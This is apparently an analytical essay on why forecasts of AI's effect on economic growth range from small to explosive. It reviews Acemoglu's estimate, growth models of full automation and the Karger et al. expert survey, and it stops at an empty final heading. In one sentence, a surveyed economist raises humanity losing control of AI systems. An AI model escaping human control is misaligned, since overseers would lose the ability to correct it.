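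People who expect explosive growth usually put AI in a different class, as a substitute for human labour. Machines have replaced labour before, and Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti attribute around half of past economic growth to automation, according to a summary of a talk on AI by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance. In every earlier case, though, people moved to tasks that machines could not do. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who reviewed growth models of full automation, find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. That would also end the long-standing regularities of frontier growth. Since all the many precedents are for partial automation, the choice of class depends mostly on how complete a forecaster expects automation to be.

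Fisher and Severini argue that such choices depend more on people's views of history than on technical knowledge of AI. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, one of their main examples, agrees with Charles Jones that individual technologies eventually run out of improvements and that new ones take over. But Kurzweil thinks each new technology improves faster than the last, and concludes that progress is heading for a singularity in the 2040s. Jones thinks the new technologies may only have kept growth from slowing.

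Each side therefore has to add a claim that the growth record does not contain. Sceptics need a reason to think that AI will leave important work undone, as earlier technologies did. Charles Jones expects people to keep doing some tasks for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If any such work is essential and hard to replace, it could limit growth however capable AI becomes at everything else. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to the weight economists give these bottlenecks.

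Those who expect explosive growth need evidence that AI will be able to do nearly all such work at a cost firms will pay. They also have to show that reinvesting the extra output in AI and research would outpace the growing difficulty of finding and using new ideas. Bayesian Investor relies on the rapid increase in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and claims that the pattern will extend to physical work. That claim is the uncertain step, because most of the tasks in the data are done on a computer.

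## The assumptions that separate small from explosive forecasts

Economists put their views about automation and bottlenecks into models as numbers, and a few of these numbers account for most of the difference between the forecasts.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the economy's productivity gain from small improvements equals the share of the economy that improves multiplied by the average cost saving there. If AI cuts costs by 10% in activities worth 5% of GDP, productivity rises by 0.5%.

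To find the share, he combined two studies. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had asked the language model GPT-4 to judge how far AI could do each of 19,265 tasks in a US database of occupations. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed if AI could affect more than half of the activities in it. He then weighted occupations by their total wages, which gave 20% of the economy. But automating an exposed task does not always pay. Maja Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision within ten years. Acemoglu had no similar estimate for language models, so he applied the 23% to all exposed tasks:

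0.200 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6% of the economy

He took the cost saving from two experiments. People who used ChatGPT for short writing tasks finished about 40% faster, and customer service workers with an AI assistant resolved requests about 14% faster. The average is 27%. This is a saving on labour, which makes up 53.5% of costs in the exposed industries, so the saving on total costs is smaller:

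0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144, or 14.4%

Multiplying the two results gives 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, the published TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years. The table shows how much the result changes with the inputs. The first four rows are his own variants, and the last two extend his formula.

| Assumption | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Published estimate | 0.66% |
| Smaller savings on tasks that are hard for AI to learn | 0.53% |
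| A third experiment, on programmers, included in the average | 0.89% |
| Firms can profitably automate 30% of exposed tasks | About 0.9% |
| Firms automate every exposed task | 2.9% |
| Firms automate every exposed task and save all the labour cost | 10.7% |

In the second row, "hard" tasks are those without a clear measure of success, such as diagnosing or advising. They make up about 27% of exposed tasks, and Acemoglu assumed a labour saving of 7% for them, half the saving in customer service. He left the programmers out of his main estimate because they had an unusually well-defined assignment, which they finished 56% faster with AI.

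Even the last row implies only about one percentage point of growth a year, and it applies Hulten's theorem to changes much larger than those for which the theorem is accurate. A critic who argues for a much higher estimate therefore has to reject either the 20% figure or the structure of the calculation.

### What the calculation leaves out

Both can be questioned, because the experiments tested tools built on GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the 20% describes tasks that such models, with additional software, might eventually do. Acemoglu leaves out new tasks that AI might create and further improvements in work that machines already do. He also leaves out AI's effects on science, because he does not expect them to be large within ten years.

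He accepts that new tasks could raise productivity considerably, but says in MIT's article on the economics of AI that nobody yet knows what they will be. Some could do harm, such as producing deepfakes or manipulative advertising. In a calculation he calls very speculative, such activities raise GDP by 2% but reduce welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption.

Other omissions make his estimate too high. Fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and firms often have to reorganise before a new technology raises their productivity, which took decades with earlier digital technologies. Acemoglu therefore treats 0.66% as an upper bound. That is reasonable if AI stays roughly as capable as it was in 2023. If later systems can do many more tasks, the bound no longer holds, and slow adoption might not offset the additional gains.

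### Workers that output can buy

The case for explosive growth is that AI could restore the link between output and the number of workers, which falling birth rates broke. Firms can use their output to buy more machines but not to create more workers, so a country that doubles only its machines gets much less than twice the output. If machines could do everything workers do, firms could expand their workforce by buying machines.

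Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, show this with a very simple economy:

Y = AK + BL

Y is output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of people, A is the output of each machine, and B is the output of each person. As machines multiply, people's share of output becomes negligible, and growth depends on how quickly machines can build more machines. If every ten machines could build three more each year after replacing the ones that wear out, output would grow by 30% a year without any new ideas. If the machines also improved, growth would accelerate.

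Such machines could be expensive and still be worth buying. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, firms start to buy robots when equipment per worker is valuable enough relative to a robot's price. The United States has about $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers. If capital earns a third of income, a robot that could fully replace a worker would be worth buying at any price up to about $850,000, provided it lasted as long as other equipment. This limit rises with wages. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if full automation is possible at any price, it will probably come eventually, even if robots never get cheaper.

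In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how fast an economy of AI workers could grow. They start from a rough estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 computations a second. At 2023 prices, the hardware and electricity to match it would cost about $15,000. With technology held constant, their model gives growth above 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of an AI worker and s is the share of output that the economy invests. At $15,000 per worker, the economy has to invest 20% of its output, about what Western countries have historically saved. But if the brain performs 10^16 computations a second, which is also plausible, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold error in the brain estimate would delay the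 result by roughly eight years if that trend continued.

The calculation assumes that software will become as efficient as the brain, and it ignores the cost of robot bodies and the effect of such huge orders on the price of chips. The number of AI workers that existing chips could run is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu thought in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million. Trammell and Korinek use the same brain estimate but calculate that Nvidia's chips could run about 10 million in early 2026, even though the stock of chips had grown enormously since 2023.

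An economy can also grow without making the average person richer, as when a country's population and GDP both double. A growing AI workforce, however, would have to provide a fixed number of humans with ever more goods and services. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth significantly harder if AI did not also speed up research.

### Research that speeds up research

Most growth models describe research with an equation like this:

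g = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, g its growth rate, R the amount of research and δ a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research speeds up progress, and is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Doubling R multiplies g by 2^λ, and doubling A divides it by 2^β.

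Once computers can do the research, R can grow with output, which pays for the computers, and output in turn grows with A. If R rises in step with A, so that R = cA for some constant c, the equation becomes

g = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. The next table gives estimates of λ/β collected by Trammell and Korinek. The last column shows how the growth rate would change each time A doubled if λ were 1.

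| Field | λ/β | Growth rate after A doubles |
|---|---|---|
| US economy (Bloom and colleagues) | About 1/3 | 25% of its previous value |
| US economy, allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability | About 3/5 | 63% |
| Semiconductors | About 5 | 174% |
| AI software | Above 1 | More than 100% |

The second row uses work by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, who argue that as a larger share of the population went into research, the average researcher became less able, which made ideas look harder to find than they were. Firms using AI could avoid this problem by running many copies of the best system. The figure for semiconductors assumes that chip research did not benefit from discoveries in other industries. For AI software, the computing power needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year. This means efficiency has roughly doubled each year, while the number of AI researchers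 has grown a little more slowly. Some of the progress probably came from having more computers for experiments, which would make the true ratio lower.

The economy-wide estimates imply that automating research alone would not cause explosive growth. With λ/β at 1/3, it would raise long-run productivity growth only from a third to a half of the population growth rate. It could still cause a temporary surge. Nvidia's chips might support 10 million AI researchers, as many as there are human researchers worldwide today, and the stock of those chips has been doubling about every ten months. Trammell and Korinek add that a surge could speed up the invention of machines that do all other work, which would make fast growth last.

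### What reinvested output adds

The condition λ > β applies when research is automated but production still depends on human workers. The requirement is weaker when capital does more of the work in production. Suppose that the human population is constant and output is

Y = A · K^α

where α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. If the economy invests a constant share of its output, K eventually grows in proportion to Y. Replacing Y with K in the equation and rearranging gives K proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). With α at one third, a doubling of A eventually raises capital 2.8-fold. Part of that capital consists of computers doing research, so R also grows faster than A. Growth then accelerates if

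λ/β > 1 − α

| Value of α | λ/β needed for acceleration |
|---|---|
| 0.33, roughly capital's share of income today | 0.67 |
| 0.68 | 0.32, the economy-wide estimate |
| 0.95, if machines do all the work and natural resources earn 5% of income | 0.05 |

Erdil and Besiroglu use the middle row to argue that explosive growth does not depend on optimistic assumptions about research. Even if ideas get harder to find as quickly as Bloom and colleagues estimated, growth will still accelerate if α is above 0.68. But α is about a third today, so automation would have to roughly double it. Their argument assumes that AI can replace most human labour in production as well as in research.

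Automating production has a large effect on growth even if research does not speed up. In the same kind of model, long-run growth equals the growth of A divided by 1 − α. If A grows by 1% a year, output grows by about 1.5% when α is one third and by 20% when α is 0.95.

### Feedback between fields

These equations treat all research as one activity, but better chips help AI programmers and better AI could help chip designers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several fields whose discoveries make research in the others more productive. The model has a technological feedback loop between the fields and an economic one, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A field with λ/β below 1 can therefore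 still contribute to explosive growth.

In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Most arguments for explosive growth require AI to do nearly all work. But the simulation is simple, and its result depends on AI doing all software research. AI laboratories already use AI in their research, though people still do part of the work.

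Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* roughly estimates the chance that each loop alone would keep AI progress accelerating: about 50% for better AI software, 65% for improvements in chip technology and 80% for the production of more chips. These odds are judgements, and they do not independently support the simulation, because they draw on mathematical work by two of the simulation's authors, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden. The odds also concern progress in AI, and its effect on GDP would depend on what work AI still could not do.

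### How much a bottleneck can hold back

Consider an economy with two equally important groups of tasks. AI takes over one group and raises its output a hundredfold, while the output of the other stays the same. The effect on total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one kind of output can replace another:

Y = (½ · x^ρ + ½ · z^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

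Here x is the output of the AI group and z that of the human group. Both start at 1, and x then rises to 100. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and total output becomes 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5), or 1.98. With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, and total output becomes (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or 30.25. The same technology therefore roughly doubles output or raises it about thirtyfold, depending on σ. When σ is below 1, further gains in the AI group's productivity add little to total output. With σ = 0.5, even unlimited output from AI could only double the total.

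Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the US that range from 0.45 to 0.87. In this example with unlimited AI output, the lowest estimate gives a 1.8-fold gain and the highest gives a gain of more than a hundredfold. The range is too wide to show whether bottlenecks would be severe.

The example also keeps workers in their old tasks, but people whose work AI had taken over could move to the remaining tasks. The table uses Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, which allows for this, with σ = 0.5 and unlimited output from AI.

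| Share of tasks AI does | Total output if workers stay put | Total output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6%, as in Acemoglu's estimate | 1.05 times | 1.10 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Bottlenecks therefore limit growth severely while people still do half of the tasks, but much less once they do only a few. Automating 90% of tasks would raise output a hundredfold. If that took less than about 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year; if it took 50 years, growth would average just under 10%.

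These are upper limits, because no AI has unlimited output. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI added only nine times as much labour as people already supply, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. They also have no good estimate of the share of tasks that would remain unautomated. For these reasons, they consider this argument weaker than the ones about AI workers and research.

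The speed of automation matters as well as its extent. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year produces steady growth. With σ = 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year makes output grow by 2% a year, close to the US rate since 1870. Past growth is therefore compatible with continuous automation and strong bottlenecks. Growth of 30% a year would require automating about 12% of the remaining tasks each year, with capital also growing by 30%. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough.

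### Benjamin Jones and Davidson on bottlenecks

In his review of Davidson's 2021 report, Benjamin Jones argues that bottlenecks explain why impressive technologies have had modest effects on growth. In 2018, a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Yet agriculture's share of GDP has fallen from about half to a couple of percent, because food became cheap and people spent their money on other things. The price of computing has fallen even faster. Services that improve slowly, such as repairing a window or setting a broken bone, take up a growing share of spending, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease.

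He also doubts that more machines would help much with some tasks, even if AI could do them. A self-driving car saves the driver's labour but does not make the journey faster, and more of these cars could make traffic worse. Higher productivity in transport would require a new way to travel, so it would depend on how quickly AI could invent one.

Davidson replied that AI could expand many services before bottlenecks became serious. If AI matched the best human experts, everyone could have as much medical advice, tutoring or legal help as they wanted. Where the law requires a licensed doctor or lawyer, AI could do most of the work and the human could approve it. AI could also guide plumbers and factory workers through difficult jobs. Davidson cited the large pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers as a sign of how valuable this guidance might be.

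Jones answered that as soon as the supply of these services grew, their price would fall and their share of GDP would shrink. He calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson, who used what he considered a standard elasticity of two thirds, got a fourfold increase. In the two-group example, Jones's 50% figure requires an elasticity of about 0.37, below the range that Erdil and Besiroglu cite. It therefore looks too low, especially since it leaves no room for workers to move to other tasks. But even a fourfold increase would have to happen within about five years to push average growth above 30%.

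They also disagreed about how much growth AI could bring to poor countries. Davidson had suggested that much of the growth could come from raising world consumption to the level of today's rich. Jones objected that poor countries mostly fail to use existing technology because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no explanation of how AI would solve these problems. Davidson replied that a shortage of skills also contributes, since skilled migrants to poor countries earn nearly as much as they would at home. AI could supply those skills, but doing so would not remove a corrupt government.

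By the end of the exchange, Davidson and Jones were closer than their forecasts suggest. Davidson agreed that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth if AI was limited to services that need no new infrastructure. After that, growth would depend on AI finding other things people valued, such as much longer lives. Jones found a decade of 30% growth more plausible than a century of it. Davidson also suggested that growth could stay fast for longer if GDP included what AI systems and robots consume, though that consumption would not directly benefit people.

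### Regulation, energy and experiments

Governments might limit the largest training runs, forbid AI in courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to withhold data. Such rules could stop explosive growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu think they probably would not. Better software and cheaper chips keep reducing the cost of training a given AI system, so governments would have to monitor ever smaller projects. Countries that restricted AI would also fall behind those that did not. Davidson makes the same point about workers and firms that resist automation. If even one region allowed automation, its economy would grow until others copied it or it dominated world output.

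Erdil and Besiroglu's historical example is Britain, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took both abroad from the 1780s on, and by the 1840s the government had given up. But Britain was trying to keep a technology from its rivals while using it at home, so the example shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading but is weaker evidence about whether governments would restrict one they feared themselves.

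Energy sets a more definite limit. Trammell and Korinek note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth. If energy use grew in step with output at 30% a year, it would equal all of that sunlight after about 32 years. If people could capture only 1% of the sunlight, energy use would reach that limit after about 15 years. More efficient machines would delay these limits. Energy could therefore end explosive growth within decades, though it does not prevent such growth from starting.

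Land and minerals might slow growth sooner. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income today, which suggests they are not yet a serious constraint, but their share would rise if everything else became abundant. Trammell and Korinek expect that growth would accelerate for a substantial period first.

Physical experiments could limit research in a way that extra computing power cannot fix. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a programme that takes ten years will still take ten years with a thousand times as many researchers. In the ideas equation, λ would then be close to zero once research was extensive. Progress might also depend on data from ordinary economic activity, such as how new products perform in use, and these data accumulate only as fast as the economy grows. Trammell and Korinek think AI could reduce the first problem, because large connected systems may share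 work better than separate human minds, but they do not claim to know by how much.

Competition might slow research too. A firm invests in an invention because it expects to profit until a better one replaces it. If AI produced new inventions constantly, each would be profitable for such a short time that firms might stop paying for research. Governments could pay for it instead, as they already do for much basic science.

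### Assumptions by camp

The table compares the assumptions behind three positions. It leaves out Trammell and Korinek because they work out what follows from different assumptions without saying which are likely.

| Assumption | Small gain: Acemoglu | Bottlenecks prevail: Benjamin Jones | Explosive growth plausible: Davidson, Erdil and Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Ten years | Up to 2100 | Up to 2100 |
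| Tasks AI does | 4.6% of the economy | Many, but probably not all | Nearly all |
| Gain from automating half of tasks | Does not arise | 50% | Fourfold (Davidson) |
| Supply of labour | People only | People remain essential for some tasks | Grows with investment in AI |
| Effect on research | No transformation within ten years | Limited by experiments and physical laws | Higher output pays for faster research |
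| Resistance and regulation | Not modelled | Would slow growth considerably | Would probably delay it, not prevent it |

Acemoglu's column does not directly contradict the last one, because a forecaster could expect AI to add less than 0.1 points a year until the mid-2030s and still think explosive growth plausible later in the century. Jones and Davidson do contradict each other, mostly because of the difference in the second row. If AI can do every task, including physical work, no human tasks remain as bottlenecks, and the elasticity between human and AI work stops mattering.

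### Why past measurements do not settle the values

Economists have estimated most of these quantities from historical data, but people did all the research and most other work in the economies that produced the data. Full automation would change the quantities. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour has been below 1 because there has always been work machines could not do. In Trammell and Korinek's models, it becomes infinite once machines can do all of it. Capital's share of income, now about a third, could rise to 95% for the same reason.

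The share of tasks that AI will leave to people is even harder to estimate from the past. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a list of present-day tasks, but new tasks keep appearing. Web developers and data scientists did not exist a few decades ago. Trammell and Korinek warn that extrapolating from such lists could make full automation look much closer than it is. But people have a limited set of abilities, and a machine with all of them could do the new tasks too.

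Research is the clearest case of history fitting two incompatible theories. Bloom and colleagues could estimate the ratio of λ to β but not either value separately. Suppose that research effort grows by 4% a year and productivity by 1.3%, roughly as in the US. This could be because ideas get harder to find, with λ = 1 and β = 3, or because research is already close to a maximum speed, set by the time experiments take, so that adding researchers makes almost no difference.

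Suppose AI suddenly increases research effort tenfold. Under the first explanation, productivity growth jumps to about 13% a year and then falls back as ideas get harder to find, leaving productivity a little more than twice as high as it would have been. Under the second, growth stays at about 1.3%. No country has multiplied its research effort tenfold in a few years, so we can't use a past case to tell the two explanations apart.

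Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the odds of explosive growth at about even. They are not confident in this estimate, partly because it requires applying economic models to conditions in which nobody has tested them. A sceptic who uses today's elasticity to predict how an economy would behave with 90% of its tasks automated has the same problem.

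## What surveys of experts reveal about their disagreement

Past data cannot settle these assumptions, so forecasters have to use their judgement. Karger and colleagues designed a survey to show where those judgements differ. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The AI experts were 27 employees of AI companies and 25 policy researchers. The superforecasters were people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments.

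### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger and colleagues described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good doctoral student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

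The scenarios described what AI could do, and an ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly people and firms would use AI.

Respondents gave each scenario a probability. They then forecast US GDP growth, first based on everything they believed and then assuming each scenario in turn had come true. The survey took eight hours on average. The table shows the average probability of rapid progress and the median growth forecasts.

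| Group | Probability of rapid progress | Growth 2025–2029, overall | Growth 2025–2029, if rapid | Growth 2045–2049, overall | Growth 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 18% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall forecasts are close to the recent US average of 2.4% a year, but higher than official ones. The two other long-run forecasts that Karger and colleagues found for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%. AI cannot explain the whole difference, because economists forecast 2.0% even if AI progress is slow.

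In the rapid-progress scenario, the economists expect growth of 3.5% a year, which would leave the US economy about 25% larger in 2050 than their overall forecast implies. The US has grown faster before, averaging 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973, although its population was also growing faster then. GDP growth also understates how much change the economists expect. In the same scenario, they expect the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and labour productivity to grow by 4% a year, about twice the recent rate.

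No group's median forecast comes near the 30% threshold for explosive growth, but forecasts vary widely within each group. Assuming rapid progress, a quarter of the AI experts forecast growth of 10% or more in the late 2040s, and another quarter forecast about 3% or less.

Another survey question helps to explain why AI experts expect faster growth than economists. If AI progresses rapidly, economists think people will use generative AI in 62% of working hours by 2050, and AI experts say 60%. The two groups therefore expect almost the same adoption by this measure, but different effects on output. The measure leaves out work that AI does without a person, and the two groups may disagree most about that work.

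### The reasons respondents gave

Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that AI would be adopted slowly and unevenly, and they compared it with the slow spread of electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, climate change and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. In their summary of the study, Karger and colleagues report that some economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever had.

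The economists either expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did, with adoption continuing beyond 2050, or they think something else will keep growth down even after firms have adopted it. If slow adoption were the main obstacle and ended sooner, growth under rapid AI progress should be much faster in the late 2040s than in the late 2020s, because firms would have had 20 more years to adopt the technology. The economists' median forecast rises only from 3.3% to 3.5% between those periods, while the AI experts' rises from 3.7% to 5.3%.

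Some respondents expected very capable AI to reduce growth. One economist wrote that humanity could lose control of AI systems or of global stability, and that the resulting catastrophe might cut GDP growth to zero. Others thought that many people would stop working. A low growth forecast therefore does not always reflect doubt about what AI will be able to do.

The fifth of respondents with the highest overall forecasts for 2030 wrote more about scientific breakthroughs, which they expected to outweigh the obstacles. Some questioned whether US GDP would still be a useful measure, because it might not include production in space. Superforecasters were the only group to give the historical growth trend as their main reason. AI policy researchers were the most likely to mention the danger of an investment bubble.

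Respondents also disagreed about where AI's effects would appear in the statistics. Many noted that AI needs heavy investment in data centres and energy, so that much of the gain in labour productivity would come from extra capital rather than total factor productivity (TFP). Some expected a temporary rise in TFP like the one during the computing boom of the late 1990s.

### Disagreement about AI or about economics

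Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) instead compares published forecasts. Its table begins with estimates from Goldman Sachs and from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, who in 2023 expected 2.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. Cunningham concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters differ mainly about how fast AI will improve, and much less about its present economic effects, how quickly it will spread or how easily it can replace human work.

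The largest published growth forecasts assume AGI, and the smallest do not. Economists usually publish a forecast for only one level of AI capability. Acemoglu's paper, for example, does not estimate how much growth AGI would cause, so readers cannot tell whether he would agree with Korinek and Suh if he also assumed AGI.

Karger and colleagues could test this because all their respondents considered the same scenarios. They combined the forecasts into one distribution and divided its variance, a standard measure of spread, into four parts. Two parts come from individual forecasters' uncertainty about which scenario will occur and how fast the economy would grow in it. The other two come from disagreement between forecasters about the odds of the scenarios and about growth within them. If Cunningham's view also holds for the respondents, disagreement about the odds should account for more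 of the variance than disagreement about growth within the scenarios.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters and two scenarios.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 40% | 10% |
| Growth if progress is rapid | 8% | 6% |
| Growth otherwise | 2% | 2.4% |
| Overall growth forecast | 4.4% | 2.8% |

Most of the gap between A's and B's overall forecasts comes from the different probabilities they give rapid progress. If both gave it 25%, their overall forecasts would be 3.5% and 3.3%.

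The variance that comes from disagreement about the odds is

V = Var(p) × D²

where Var(p) is the variance of the forecasters' probabilities and D is the difference in average growth between the scenarios. Here, both probabilities are 15 points from their average of 25%, so Var(p) is 0.15², or 0.0225. Average growth is 7.6% under rapid progress and 2.24% otherwise. (The first average is closer to A's forecast because A gives rapid progress more weight.) D is therefore 5.36 points and V is about 0.65, which is 11% of the total variance of 6.05.

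Because D is squared, the result depends heavily on how much the scenarios matter for growth. Suppose A and B each lowered their forecast for rapid progress by three points, to 5% and 3%, and changed nothing else. They would disagree as much as before about the odds and the effects, but the shares would change, as the second column of the next table shows. The last column gives the published result for the economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–2029.

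| Source of variance | A and B | A and B, with rapid growth three points lower | Economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 28% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 11% | 16.1% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 78% | 54% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the odds of the scenarios | 11% | 7% | 0.3% |

In the original example, disagreement about the odds matters more than three times as much as disagreement about effects. With the lower growth forecasts, it matters less.

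Among the economists, disagreement about effects accounts for over 50 times as much variance as disagreement about the odds, so Karger and colleagues reject Cunningham's conclusion. The two other expert groups and the public show the same pattern. In forecasts of growth in the late 2040s, disagreement about effects accounts for 19% of the variance among economists and 31% among AI experts, while disagreement about the odds accounts for less than 1% in both groups.

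The uncertainty within individual forecasts is far larger than either kind of disagreement. The median economist's 80% range for growth in 2025–2029 runs from 1% to 4% overall, and from 1.2% to 5.5% under rapid progress. These ranges overlap so much that 3% growth in 2029 would be weak evidence of which scenario had occurred.

### Why the odds count for so little

The economists' results imply that D is only about one percentage point. Their median forecasts for 2025–2029 are consistent with this, at 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress.

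Because the difference is so small, even strong disagreement about the odds of rapid progress would hardly affect growth forecasts. The middle half of economists put those odds between about 7% and 20%, and moving from one end of that range to the other would raise an overall forecast by only 0.13 percentage points. The middle half of their overall forecasts runs from 2% to 3%, so most of that spread must have another cause.

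The published calculation leaves out some disagreement about AI because it combines the slow and moderate scenarios. Respondents gave ranges of uncertainty only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, so Karger and colleagues had to infer a single distribution for the other two. Economists disagreed most about the slow scenario, and the middle half of them gave it a probability between 17% and 60%. Moving the difference between those figures from the slow scenario to the moderate one would raise growth by about 0.26 points. This is more than the effect of the rapid scenario, but only about a quarter of the spread in overall forecasts.

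Disagreement about the odds is therefore a minor cause of the different growth forecasts among these economists, because most of them expect even rapid progress to add little to growth. Forecasters of explosive growth dispute that expectation. If D were about seven points instead of one and nothing else changed, disagreement about the odds would matter as much as disagreement about effects. But people who expected such large effects would probably also disagree more about their size, so D could have to be even larger for the two to matter equally.

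The probability of rapid AI progress largely determines the overall growth forecast of someone who thinks such progress would raise growth to 20%, but it hardly matters to the forecast of someone who thinks growth would rise only to 3.5%.

### What the survey could have missed

The rapid scenario covers several abilities, which might not arrive together. Respondents had to choose the scenario that fitted best overall, so two people could both choose "rapid progress" but imagine AI with different abilities. Any resulting difference in their growth forecasts would count as disagreement about economics, although it was partly about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

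That is only partly reassuring. Respondents who assumed slow progress in robotics had good reason to expect bottlenecks, more than those who took the scenario literally. Also, in the scenario AI surpasses people at "most" tasks, which could mean 60% or 99%, and that difference is large if the remaining tasks are bottlenecks.

Dividing a continuous range of capability into three scenarios has a similar effect. Two respondents could agree on where the rapid scenario begins while one imagined AI that barely reached that point and the other imagined AI far beyond it. AI company employees with the most extreme expectations may have had no scenario that matched their views.

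The survey also displayed historical data prominently beside the questions, which Karger and colleagues suggest may have kept forecasts too close to past growth. Superforecasters relied openly on the historical trend, and other respondents may have done so without saying it. A recent trend is a reasonable starting point for 2029 but a more debatable one for the late 2040s after AI has surpassed people at most tasks. No second group answered the same questions without the data, so nobody can tell how large any effect was.

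Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% a year to stop a few extreme answers from dominating the variance, though some AI experts had forecast much more. The cap can hide disagreement about the odds of rapid progress or about its effects. Suppose two experts agree that rapid progress would bring 30% growth and no progress 2%, but one puts the odds of rapid progress at 10% and the other at 40%. The cap reduces D, the gap between the two growth rates, from 28 points to 8, which cuts the variance due to their disagreement about the odds to about one-twelfth. If one expert instead expected rapid progress to bring 10% growth and the other 30%, the cap would remove their disagreement about effects altogether.

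The cap would make little difference for the economists, few of whom forecast such fast growth. It probably affected the AI experts' results for the late 2040s more. Their median forecasts put growth under rapid progress about 1.9 percentage points above the average of the other two scenarios, but the published variances imply a difference of only about 1.2 points.

Karger and colleagues also excluded mathematically inconsistent answers. A respondent's answers could be inconsistent if they gave rapid progress a high probability and a large effect on growth but gave too narrow a range for the overall forecast. These may be the respondents whose growth forecasts depend most on how likely they think rapid progress is. A table in the study shows that 7% of economists' forecasts and 22% of AI experts' forecasts for growth in 2025–2029 were excluded, although the text gives 11% to 21% for economists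 across all questions and periods.

The survey by Karger and colleagues could miss a small perceived chance of explosive growth. Respondents gave only their 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, the values they thought growth had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of staying below. An economist who thought 30% growth had a 5% chance could give the same three numbers as one who thought it impossible. The researchers then fitted a symmetrical bell curve to each person's growth forecasts, which cannot represent a long upper tail. The medians therefore show that few respondents consider explosive growth likely, but not how many would rule it out.

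The sample may also differ from the wider profession. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave some answers more weight to correct for this. They had invited famous economists, including Nobel Prize winners, as a separate group, but only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from it.

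### How both conclusions can hold

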